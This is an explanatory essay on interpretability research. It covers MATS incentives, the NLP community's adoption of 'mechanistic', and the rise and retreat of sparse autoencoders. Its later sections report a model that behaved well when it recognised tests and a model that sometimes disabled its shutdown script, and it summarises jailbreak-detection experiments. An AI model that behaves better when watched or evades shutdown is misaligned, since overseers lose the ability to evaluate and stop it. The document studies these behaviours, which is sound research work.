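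The weaker claim seems likely to be true, since employers are more relaxed about side projects their managers respect, and it is much less damning. People have offered only opinions for and against the recruiting claim, but there is reason to doubt it. A company that wants engineers can hire them directly, and only 3.7% of the MATS alumni surveyed by 2024 said they worked on AI capabilities. That figure is self-reported and leaves out people on safety teams whose work ends up improving a product. Still, if companies were using the programme to staff their capabilities teams, they got few people from it.

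Motives seem to differ between scholars with mentors at the large AI companies and the rest. MATS asked mentors to rate how strongly each scholar was motivated by reducing AI risk, on a scale where 5 meant someone who might change focus entirely if it became too inconvenient. The median rating was 8. Of the scholars rated 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at one of these companies, compared with 27% of those rated 6 or higher. MATS staff thought company mentors probably both judged more strictly and attracted more scholars with weaker motives. A critic thought the second explanation far more likely, and added that mentors who had chosen to work at such companies were not the people to ask. The ratings covered scholars in all topics, so the split is not direct evidence about interpretability. But that cohort's interpretability scholars had unusually good reasons to want company jobs, because, as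 Nanda pointed out in the same discussion, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had some of the best teams in the subject.

### Short feedback loops

Many researchers think the main cause is simpler, which is that beginners can get something done in interpretability. Nanda's guide sorts research skills by how long it takes to find out whether you did them well. That takes minutes or hours for writing and running an experiment, weeks for deciding when to abandon a project, and months for having good ideas. Interpretability lets beginners spend most of their time on the fast skills, because the models they need are small and cheap to run.

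Short fellowships favour research that produces quick results. In a ten-week programme, a scholar whose experiments take a day can run dozens of them, discard most and write up the best, while a theorist who needs three months to find out whether a definition is any good has nothing to present at the end. Many first-time mentors at MATS had expected the programme to advance their own research more than it did, and Rocket and colleagues attributed this to what is possible in ten weeks. Publishing also favours small projects, since a study of one behaviour in one model makes a natural paper. Mentors judged that 77% of the scholars they assessed could produce a first-author paper at a top conference within a year.

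In a 2025 interview with podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. He thought this was partly because it is easy to start and has good teaching material, and partly because people find the idea of understanding an alien mind romantic. Another researcher, who had talked to many people who joined the field, heard that its projects are cleaner than most and that academics find it less strange than the rest of alignment. That helps to explain why university researchers could join so easily under the field's name.

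How tractable a research area is depends partly on what people have built for it. Interpretability is easier to start than newer areas of safety because people have written the ARENA exercises, made free code libraries and recorded hours of walkthroughs. Money and mentoring can also turn an obscure idea into a tractable one. A mentor told MATS that its third programme, in the winter of 2022–23, had led to "the whole line of steering vectors". By the time Nanda wrote his guide, making a steering vector was an exercise for beginners. The same effort on tutorials for a neglected subject might make it tractable for more people too, although tutorials will not shorten an experiment that takes months.

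### Looking where the light is

Critics who accept the tractability account find it no more comforting than the incentive account. They compare the field to a man who loses his keys in a dark park but looks for them under a street lamp because he can see there. Interpretability gives quick, visible results, they say, but nobody has convincingly explained how following a superhuman system's thoughts would be enough to keep it safe, and too few people work on the harder problems. One researcher who often makes this argument described work on those problems as soul-grinding and said that no hidden commercial motive is needed to explain the shortage. On this view, people avoid the harder problems because the work is miserable.

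Another participant in that discussion put more of the blame on academic incentives. Researchers earn credit for work that is recognisably difficult and finished. Progress on a whole plan for aligning AI is much harder to define, so few people get credit for attempting one.

Defenders can reply that some interpretability research is useful. Many proposals for aligning AI rely at some point on better interpretability tools, so progress on the tools helps nearly all of them. Nanda no longer expects anyone to understand a large model completely, but he thinks partial understanding will help people test and monitor models and investigate incidents. He also told Wiblin that the field still needs people, because AI safety as a whole has far too few and some people are much better suited to interpretability than to anything else. This is a good reason for a particular person to join, but it does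 not answer the critics' complaint that too many of the available people go into one area because each makes the same reasonable choice.

### A worked choice with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a researcher is choosing between an interpretability project and one on the theory of agency. She scores each from 0 to 1 on its expected value for safety, the chance of a paper within a year and the chance of a job afterwards. She cares mostly about safety, so she weights it 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each.

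| | Weight | Interpretability | Theory of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected safety value | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chance of a paper | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a job | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weighted total | | 0.58 | 0.52 |

She chooses interpretability, although she thinks the theory project is better for safety and gives safety more weight than the paper and the job combined. The theory project's advantage in safety is worth 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to her. Interpretability's advantage is worth 0.10 for the paper and 0.08 for the job, a total of 0.18. She would choose theory if the two projects were equally likely to lead to a paper, or equally likely to lead to a job, so her choice can't be attributed to tractability or career incentives alone.

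She would choose the theory project instead if she gave safety a weight above about 0.69, with the rest split evenly between paper and job. She would also switch if she came to rate the theory project above 0.8 for safety, or if a funder raised her chance of a job after it from 0.2 to more than 0.5, for example by promising a second contract. An offer of steady employment would influence someone like her more than an argument about what matters.

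Crowding could also change her mind. If she turns down a place in interpretability, one of the many other applicants will take it and do much the same work. She should therefore judge safety value by the difference she makes compared with her replacement. If this lowers interpretability's score from 0.5 to below 0.4, theory becomes the better choice.

A researcher who cares only about safety might still pick interpretability if she thinks a job would let her do more good later. Suppose getting the job would add V to the safety value of the rest of her career, measured on the same scale. Interpretability is then worth 0.5 + 0.6V and theory 0.7 + 0.2V, so interpretability is better whenever V is more than 0.5. An outside observer would see the same decision as in the table. The size of V depends on whether the job leads to useful safety work and on whether she still holds the same views after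 some years at the company. Some MATS staff worried that scholars' views would drift in company jobs, which would affect V.

### Data that could separate selection from incentive

Researchers choose the same work for very different reasons, so counting who works on what will not settle the argument. To settle it, one would need to know what they preferred before anyone offered them rewards, and whether their choices change when the rewards change.

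MATS has more of the necessary data than any other organisation that has described its records publicly. Its May 2026 overview lists applications from five cohorts, mentors' evaluations, alumni publications and the 2025 survey (MATS, 2026). The applications include people's backgrounds, their motivation and, at least for summer 2026, the research groups they chose. MATS analysed these records to improve how it selects fellows, so its published analyses cover who does well but not why people chose their topics. The same records would show whether students who still need a machine learning job prefer interpretability more than applicants who already have one, as they should if career capital is the main motive.

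People who narrowly missed a place at MATS would be even more informative. In summer 2026 MATS made 126 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. The two groups are probably similar in ability, because application records explained at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rated their scholars. If people on the waiting list for interpretability groups went on to work on interpretability anyway, their interest came first. If they instead took whatever work paid, the programme and its rewards explain much of why its scholars work on interpretability. Testing this requires following up people whom MATS turned down, but the records in the overview cover only applicants and alumni.

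The cut in interpretability places for winter 2024–25 is a similar accidental experiment, because the number of places fell for reasons unrelated to what scholars wanted. Anyone with access to the applications could check whether people who would have got an interpretability place the year before took up evaluations or control, or left the field. If they switched easily, that would suggest many scholars were following opportunities, although it would not show whether they wanted a good job or wanted to be useful.

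MATS could also ask applicants which group they would join if every group led to the same salary and the same chance of a paper. Some would give the answer that makes them look best. But MATS also records which groups they apply to, and the difference between their answers and their applications would be a rough measure of how much salary and the chance of a paper affect their choices.

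## Why language researchers adopted the word "mechanistic"

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had examined the insides of language models for years before the term "mechanistic interpretability" became popular. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue in *Mechanistic?* that many of them later adopted the term for the kind of work they already did. If they are right, part of the apparent growth of mechanistic interpretability comes from existing research taking a new name.

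### Two communities

By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing studies of how language models represent grammar. They trained probes, searched for single neurons that track sentiment or syntax, and examined attention maps, which show how strongly a model draws on each word of a text as it processes another. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. ACL's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020. By then they also knew how their methods could mislead them. Many probes seemed to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones, which suggested that the probes were learning the task themselves.

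Chris Olah came from research on image models, which dominated machine learning at the time. Interpretability there mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification, and many researchers had stopped trusting them. Olah later recalled a senior colleague at Google telling him that "all interpretability is bullshit". He called his work on circuits "mechanistic interpretability" partly to describe his method and partly to show such sceptics that it was different and worth their attention. The term first appeared in public in the Circuits articles, which he and others at OpenAI published from March 2020.

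Olah's approach was new for image models. In 2021 his group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, whose inner workings NLP researchers had been studying for five years. Some of the group's findings were new, including the induction head, a component that works with others to continue a repeated pattern, so that after "ABABA" the model predicts "B". But the group's aims and most of its methods continued existing NLP research.

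Many of the people who gathered around this work came from outside NLP, or even from outside machine learning. They joined because they feared that AI might threaten humanity's survival and hoped that understanding it would reduce the danger. MATS became one of their main routes into the field. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some of them opposed publishing at all. Their popular tutorials tended to begin the history of language model research in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who relied on them would not have learned about earlier work. Many NLP researchers did not know that the new community existed.

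### Four meanings and one technique

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which researchers use "mechanistic interpretability". The table applies them to three imaginary studies.

| Meaning | What it covers | An NLP researcher's experiment on activations | A safety newcomer's probe | An NLP researcher's test of a model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | Yes | No | No |
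| Broad technical | Any research on a model's internals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural | Any work from the newer community | No | Yes | No |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The narrow cultural meaning is the odd one, because it depends on the authors. Activation patching, a technique for finding which part of a model affects its answer, shows how this works in practice. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and records the activations. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in the city of", but replaces the activations at one place in the network with those from the first run. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 in the first run and 0.02 in an unaltered second run. If the replacement raises the second figure to 0.68, it has recovered (0.68 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 75%, of the difference. That place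 in the network therefore carries information on which the answer depends. (The numbers are invented.)

Activation patching meets even the strict technical definition of "mechanistic", since it intervenes on the model's internals and measures the effect. Two groups, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, first applied it to neural networks in 2020, and Geiger's group presented its paper at BlackboxNLP. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and others used patching to find where a model stores a fact, and then edited the fact, in a paper known as ROME. In his guide to the field that year, Neel Nanda classified activation patching as mechanistic interpretability and credited it to ROME, but placed ROME itself outside the field.

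Nanda could defend this, since ROME is best known as a way of editing models, and a technique can belong to a field even when some of its applications don't. But his guide gave no strict definition of mechanistic interpretability. It described a field that "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. The newer community also went on to use gradient-based attribution, the family of methods that includes the saliency maps Olah had wanted to distance himself from. By then, a researcher's method didn't reliably predict whether people would call her work mechanistic.

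### The dispute over credit

The two communities clashed openly when the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper on reading and controlling language models through their internal representations, but complained that it ignored about five years of work on the subject. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when people reinvented probing. Others pointed out that specific findings had already been published.

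Steering has a similar history. One MATS mentor credited the programme with steering vectors, but Nishant Subramani and two colleagues had already published a paper at a 2022 ACL conference on extracting them from language models. The idea behind them, that adding and subtracting lists of numbers can add and subtract meanings, goes back at least to work on word representations in 2013. The MATS scholars may still deserve credit for popularising the method.

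The newcomers had some excuse, because ACL's rules on circulating drafts, since relaxed, discouraged people who were used to posting results immediately. Belinkov responded to the neglect by publicly inviting them to submit to ACL conferences and BlackboxNLP. The 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop held a panel on the divide with members of both groups, where Nanda conceded that his community had made little effort to take part in specialised NLP venues.

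### Why the older researchers took up the label

By 2024, work labeled "mechanistic", the newer community's term, was attracting the doctoral students, grants and readers that established language researchers needed. When Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech asked aspiring doctoral students which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability. Charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, had given millions of dollars for such work, and student societies at elite universities discussed it over free meals. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that NLP researchers adopted the label in this financial and social setting, partly to signal that they were taking part in the same conversation.

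The word "mechanistic" was easy to adopt because it was vague. Under its broad technical meaning, a researcher could keep using the same probes and truthfully call them mechanistic, and she would gain students and attention by doing so. If the word had required her to demonstrate a complete causal mechanism, she would have had to change her experiments.

Adopting the word "mechanistic" brought NLP researchers closer to the newer interpretability community. Established NLP researchers spoke at the newer community's meetings, and newcomers submitted more papers to general machine learning conferences. Methods changed less, partly because the two groups' methods had always been similar. NLP researchers remained interested in linguistics and in the mathematical theory of what kinds of language a machine can process. The newcomers remained interested in circuits and followed Anthropic's lead,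 and its promising results with sparse autoencoders prompted many follow-up papers. The circuits approach did inspire some NLP researchers, so the label sometimes reflected a real influence on their work.

### How good is the evidence?

The history of the coinage is well supported because Olah gave his reasons himself, but the explanation for the label's spread has weaker evidence. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a single social media post for their claim that many NLP researchers took it up. In that post, Nanda remarked that people outside effective altruism now used the term, but he did not mention NLP researchers or why anyone had adopted it. Rush's result comes from an informal question, also reported in a post. No researcher in the paper says they renamed their work to get a grant or attract a student.

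Saphra and Wiegreffe are also participants in the history they describe. By their own criterion for sorting researchers, both belong to the older community, and they presented the paper at BlackboxNLP in November 2024, with Belinkov among the editors of the proceedings. They consulted both sides, and thank Olah, Nanda and Belinkov for discussing the paper with them. Insiders are the people most likely to notice a change like this. But their sympathies may have led them to see opportunism in what was partly ordinary agreement on a useful word.

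Paper counts offer some independent evidence. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences, including ACL. The keyword "mechanistic interpretability" applied to 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, a rise from about one paper in 930 to one in 200. The method suits a question about labels because it relies mainly on the words authors put in their titles and keyword lists, but it misses papers that use the term only in the body.

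These figures can't separate renaming from new work. Papers with the plain keyword "interpretability" also reached 4.4 times their 2022 number, while the conferences grew to about 2.3 times their 2022 size. Interpretability was growing faster than the conferences, so some of the 100 papers must come from people who were new to it. A study could isolate renaming by following researchers who published at BlackboxNLP before 2020 and checking whether "mechanistic" appeared in their titles before or after their methods changed. If the word appeared first, especially around the time of a grant application or a search for students, the incentive explanation would be much stronger.

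Belinkov and Bau received Open Philanthropy funding for interpretability before the public quarrel, so they did not have to belong to the newer community to get it. But Olah had written the call for proposals, so the funder may have favoured his kind of research before it favoured the word "mechanistic". Geiger's career fits the incentive account better. He was among the first to use activation patching, helped to organise a mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2024, and won a grant for his group that September. However, the newer community may simply have wanted the work he was already doing.

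### Did the communities merge?

By 2025 the label had reached the older community's own venues. The organisers of *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025) listed mechanistic interpretability first among their topics and ran a competition on locating circuits. The programme included a paper on circuit-tracing software co-written by Jack Lindsey, whom Sharkey and colleagues list as an Anthropic researcher. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) appeared at ACL's main conference that July.

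NLP research also influenced mechanistic interpretability. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", a method that NLP researchers had used and criticised since 2016. Surveys now give the older work more credit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes Saphra and people from both communities, describes scattered groups as having "increasingly converged under this term". It traces probes back through the NLP literature and sparse autoencoders back to work on sparse coding in the 1990s. It also counts studies of neural networks from the 1980s as part of mechanistic interpretability's history, decades before Olah coined the term. Mueller, Bau and Belinkov (2026) likewise offer a framework in *Computational Linguistics* that they hope will give the field "a more cohesive narrative".

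But the institutions remain separate. BlackboxNLP announced a ninth edition for 2026, with a new track on whether interpretability results can be reproduced (BlackboxNLP, 2026). The newer community held its own workshop the same year at ICML, a machine learning conference. In their proposal, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that more than 600 people attended the previous workshop, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. A footnote in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still describes mechanistic interpretability as deeply associated with Anthropic, AI safety and effective altruism, though academic laboratories increasingly pursue it. Complaints about credit have also continued, with one commenter on a safety forum asking why its members mostly ignored research by people outside the self-described mechanistic community.

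Academics also disagree about how far the label has spread. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, academia has not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic". This seems to conflict with the claim that everyone is mechanistic now, though both could be roughly right if the word is common among interpretability specialists but rare elsewhere. One keyword match in 200 papers is consistent with that.

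Some writers have tried to restore a technical meaning. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that mechanistic explanations must concern the model itself, describe real structures in it, trace causes and effects, and be open to disproof. Barez and colleagues ask that a study examine a model's internals and intervene on them to support a causal claim. By their standard, the film-review probe is not mechanistic until someone uses its direction to change the model's behavior. Everyday usage is looser. When a forum commenter wondered whether people really used the term for plain probes, another said yes and pointed to the posters at the 2026 workshop.

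### Did the money leave?

Saphra and Wiegreffe ended by warning that researchers might leave and some "generous resources could disappear" if people who feared catastrophe stopped believing that interpretability would help. Many of the newcomers worked on interpretability because of that fear, and some people who shared it already had doubts.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that his team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of reverse-engineering whole models and chose practical problems on which it could measure progress. MATS had already decided to give interpretability a smaller share of its places. Barez and colleagues describe a continuing split between researchers who want immediate uses, such as steering and monitoring, and those who still want a complete causal account.

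Interpretability funding has continued since the warning appeared. Goodfire has raised most of its venture capital in that time, and Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences have both issued calls for proposals that include interpretability. But two years is a short time to judge by, and the largest new sums went to a company rather than to universities. NLP researchers who rely on grants could still lose funding if a single dominant funder changed its mind.

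## The rise and retreat of sparse autoencoders

The newer interpretability community followed Anthropic's lead most closely on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic published its main paper on the method in October 2023, and laboratories and universities spent much of 2024 refining it. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind, which had invested as heavily in the method as anyone, reported that a much simpler tool worked better, and the team cut back its sparse autoencoder research. The episode was short and the people involved recorded their reasons at the time, so it is a good case for studying how one laboratory's result can move a field.

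### How a sparse autoencoder works

The neurons of a language model, the units that compute its activations, are hard to interpret one by one because each usually responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept has its own combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. The network can still work despite the overlap because any one passage involves only a few of the concepts.

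Researchers try to undo this overlap with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained on activations from the model. The following example, with invented numbers, has two activations and three features.

1. The autoencoder encodes the activations as feature scores. Each feature has a direction, and its score is the overlap between that direction and the activations, minus a threshold. Suppose the activations are (0.9, 0.5), the directions are (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, −0.8) and (−1, 0), and the thresholds are 0.02, 0.2 and 0.2. The overlaps are 1.02, 0.14 and −0.9, so the scores are 1.00, −0.06 and −1.10.
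2. It keeps only a few features. Negative scores become zero, which leaves (1, 0, 0).
3. It reconstructs the activations by multiplying each direction by its score and adding the results. This gives (0.8, 0.6), which is off by 0.1 in both places.
4. Researchers name the feature. They collect the texts on which it scores highest and ask a person or a language model what the texts have in common. If all of them are warm film reviews, the label might be "praise". To test the label, they ask a language model to guess the feature's scores on other texts and compare its guesses with the real scores.

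Training adjusts the directions and thresholds to reduce both the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the scores. The original version minimizes |x − x̂|² + λ·Σf, where x is the list of activations, x̂ the reconstruction, f the scores and λ the weight on the sum of the scores. With λ = 0.3, the total for the example is 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32. The first two features, with scores of 1.02 and 0.14, would reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the total would be 0.3 × 1.16, or about 0.35. Training therefore leads to the shorter description with a small error. Using few features makes the result readable but discards information.

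A researcher can steer with the same features. Raising the "praise" feature from 1 to 5 adds 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.2, 2.4) to the activations. She gets a steering vector without collecting favourable and unfavourable reviews.

### Why researchers liked it

Sparse autoencoders produce a list of concepts without the labelled examples that probes need. This appealed to safety researchers who worry about behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. Researchers could also use the same autoencoder's features for monitoring, steering or tracing how a model reaches an answer. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind adopted autoencoders in the hope that they would translate any set of activations into readable concepts.

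The main alternative, designing models to be easier to interpret from the start, looked worse. Bricken, Olah and colleagues tried to train models without superposition and gave up. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons still mixed concepts, because a model predicts text better when it represents several concepts vaguely than when it represents one clearly and leaves out the rest. Open Philanthropy had funded Alex Tamkin's work on such designs that March, and he is also an author of the October paper.

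Autoencoders also gave researchers metrics to improve. They could change the design and show a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the average number of active features. This work suited short fellowships and conference papers. Bricken and colleagues had warned that these metrics did not measure success. They wrote that they "have yet to find anything satisfactory" as a single measure of whether an autoencoder is working, which most machine learning has.

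### From a toy model to Claude

For Anthropic's first experiment, Bricken and colleagues used a small language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. They collected 8 billion sets of its activations and used them to train autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features. They studied one set of 4,096 features in detail and argued that the typical feature was interpretable. Some features responded to Arabic text, for example, and others to citations in scientific papers.

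The idea came from dictionary learning, an older branch of statistics, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic credit earlier reports by Sharkey's group and a then-recent manuscript by Hoagy Cunningham and others. In early 2024 four of the Anthropic researchers described features in an eight-layer model on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where the company publishes this work. They wrote that they still had no clear evidence that these were the model's "true features", or that they had found all of them.

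In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. This work produced the tens of millions of features and the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to the altered model, so many more people saw it than would read the paper. Asking an ordinary chatbot to bring up the bridge would have had a similar effect, but Anthropic did not compare the two.

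Other laboratories were already working on sparse autoencoders. At OpenAI, Leo Gao and others trained them on GPT-4, keeping a fixed number of the highest-scoring features instead of penalizing each one. EleutherAI improved the automatic labelling of features. University groups, including Bau's at Northeastern, used features to trace how models reach their answers. Google DeepMind designed new versions and released Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Training the collection took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3. Students could then study features without paying to train their own autoencoders.

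In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the spread of sparse autoencoders to Nanda's charisma and the number of excitable young people Nanda was mentoring. If he is right, the method spread partly through the mentoring programmes.

### Google DeepMind's test

By late 2024 Nanda's team wanted to know whether autoencoders could do anything useful that older methods could not. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published their results in March 2025. They tested autoencoders on recognising harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by a jailbreak, which is wording that gets round a model's safeguards. They expected autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a probe that relied on a few clear concepts should be less easily misled by accidents of the training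 data than one that used every activation.

They trained probes on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, using 4,046 prompts, some disguised with four kinds of jailbreak. Some harmless prompts also looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful instruction. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including two kinds of jailbreak and two kinds of dangerous-looking harmless prompt that were absent from the training data.

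The score was the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. An ordinary probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. About twenty features together fit them and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

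Smith and colleagues suspected that their autoencoders had been trained on too few conversations, so they trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. They also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered the probe's score by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the extra chat training. So the reconstruction had lost some of the information about harmful intent in the original activations.

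Autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in an early version of their data. An autoencoder feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed the flaw before running the comparison, which also helped the ordinary probe. They say this slightly biased the comparison against autoencoders, though they think they might have found the flaw another way.

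The team could not conclude much from a single task, and they could not say why the method had failed. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, or the autoencoder may have missed it. They also became unsure whether a perfect autoencoder should perform best. They called their results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. They were persuaded when other groups found the same on other tasks, including steering, where prompting did better, and removing knowledge from a model.

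The broadest of these studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues, 2025), tested autoencoder features on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The researchers varied how scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled the data were, and the features did not reliably improve on ordinary methods. In a companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results kept vanishing once they looked hard for a strong rival method.

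Google DeepMind's team stopped most of its basic research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues reasoned that the field's large investment had made sense if the method was going to transform interpretability, which now looked unlikely. They speculated that the field had invested too much. They kept using autoencoders to explore puzzling behaviour and said they might return to the research if somebody solved its main problems.

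### A steering vector from two prompts

In December 2025 the team extended the lesson to interpretability as a whole. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* opens with Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in the tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one, so the tests no longer measured what they were supposed to.

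Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic made a steering vector that represented being tested, using one prompt along the lines of "you're in a test" and another about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the vector while the model ran, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind's account, a vector from one such pair of prompts was the best method anyone found. Features from sparse autoencoders did not beat it, even though researchers had built sparse autoencoders partly to find cleaner directions of this kind.

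Subtracting the vector may have caused part of the 8% rather than revealed it, because the vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour. Nanda's team thought this unlikely here but recommends checking for it.

They advise starting from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests, and then finding a task on today's models that would show progress towards it. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first and checking after about two weeks whether an approach is working. The team had applied this to a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that sometimes disabled the script meant to shut it down. They read its written reasoning, without needing to look at its activations, and found that it was confused by being told both to finish its maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they wrote in the prompt that the shutdown took priority,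 it always complied.

The team also criticises its own choices, saying it spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity and learned little from the first six months. It now sees a strong bias among interpretability researchers, itself included, towards fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques. A field that rewards novelty would strengthen that bias, though the bias can be explained without money.

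The team anticipated the suspicion that the company had told it to do useful work. It answered that it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact, and that people outside the large companies, such as Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for much the same approach. This is a good reason to judge the argument on its merits. It is weaker evidence about pressure, because a company has good reason to leave a team alone when the team's independent judgement leads to cheap monitors and better tests. Better tests may not help the product, though, since they can make a model look worse just before its release.

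### Concepts nobody asked for

Some researchers thought the negative results had been about the wrong kind of task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, point out that detecting harmful intent and steering towards a topic both start from a concept the researcher already has. Many other methods work well for such tasks. An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations, so a probe on the originals does better, as expected. Language models are also trained to follow instructions, so prompting works well for introducing a known concept.

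Peng and colleagues recommend autoencoders for problems where the goal is to find the relevant concepts. Their first example is a large set of news headlines with figures for how much attention each one got. Researchers train an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, pick out the features that predict attention, and have a language model name them. The features included protest, economic inequality and "how to" questions. Researchers can then test these as hypotheses, including ones they would never have thought of. The second example is Lindsey's work on how a model plans the next line of a poem or does addition, which aimed to identify the concepts the model used.

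Nanda came to almost the same view. In his talk on the pivot, he said that autoencoders were "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations but did worse than simple methods when he already knew the concept he wanted. That leaves less disagreement than the word "retreat" suggests. But the case for using autoencoders for discovery has been tested less than the case against using them to detect known concepts. Peng and colleagues base the case for discovery on two lines of work, and Movva, a co-first author of their paper, also led the main study they cite. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could match autoencoders at finding flaws in a dataset, which is also a kind of discovery.

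Garriga-Alonso goes further and calls the loss of interest an overcorrection. He concedes that autoencoders still account for only about 80% of the variation in activations, that many features make no sense, and that they did not help him at all in his own research. But he regards them as the best attempt so far at breaking a model's thinking into concepts, and he considers such a breakdown the only route to a full understanding. Researchers can still use an imperfect autoencoder by treating whatever it missed as an extra component when they trace an answer. If that component matters a lot, they know the explanation is incomplete. He thinks the remaining problems need much more engineering, and perhaps a different theory of how models represent concepts.

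### Full understanding as a goal

Four days after Google DeepMind's essay, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* as a personal opinion. He wants to understand networks completely. He compares the alternatives to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which often misleads, whereas a proper debugger immediately shows which assumptions were wrong. He also argues that future systems may differ greatly from today's, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working, or to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

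Gao cites smaller explanations as evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers needed over two dozen attention heads, which are large components of a model, to explain one simple behaviour. His group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and much smaller pieces of attention heads. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his group trained new models that were easier to interpret instead of explaining an existing one.

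He also argues that researchers have an incentive to use weak tests. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers can devise. They therefore use weaker tests, on which they can show progress, because nobody wants to publish a more rigorous result that looks no more impressive than the last one. The trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity was one of these weaker tests. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

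In the replies, one critic argued that complete understanding is impossible because a model contains far more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. The critic added that if the aim is only to answer particular questions more reliably, the ambitious programme is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. A supporter answered that simple methods are limited by the evasion that Goodfire also found, and that a deeper understanding might help developers fix the cause.

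The two sides disagree mainly about time. Google DeepMind's team wants results within about a decade and gives special weight to the possibility of very powerful AI within two to five years. It accepts that some of the field should do open-ended research, though its members disagree about how much. One commenter on its essay objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the use of their theories before they had them. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another response from that month, argues that each programme is partly right but misses something.

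### The method in 2026

Sparse autoencoders are no longer the field's main hope, but researchers still use them. Google DeepMind never fully abandoned them, and three weeks after its pragmatic essay it announced Gemma Scope 2, a new collection for others to use. Papers on steering with autoencoders were still appearing in November 2026, including *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026).

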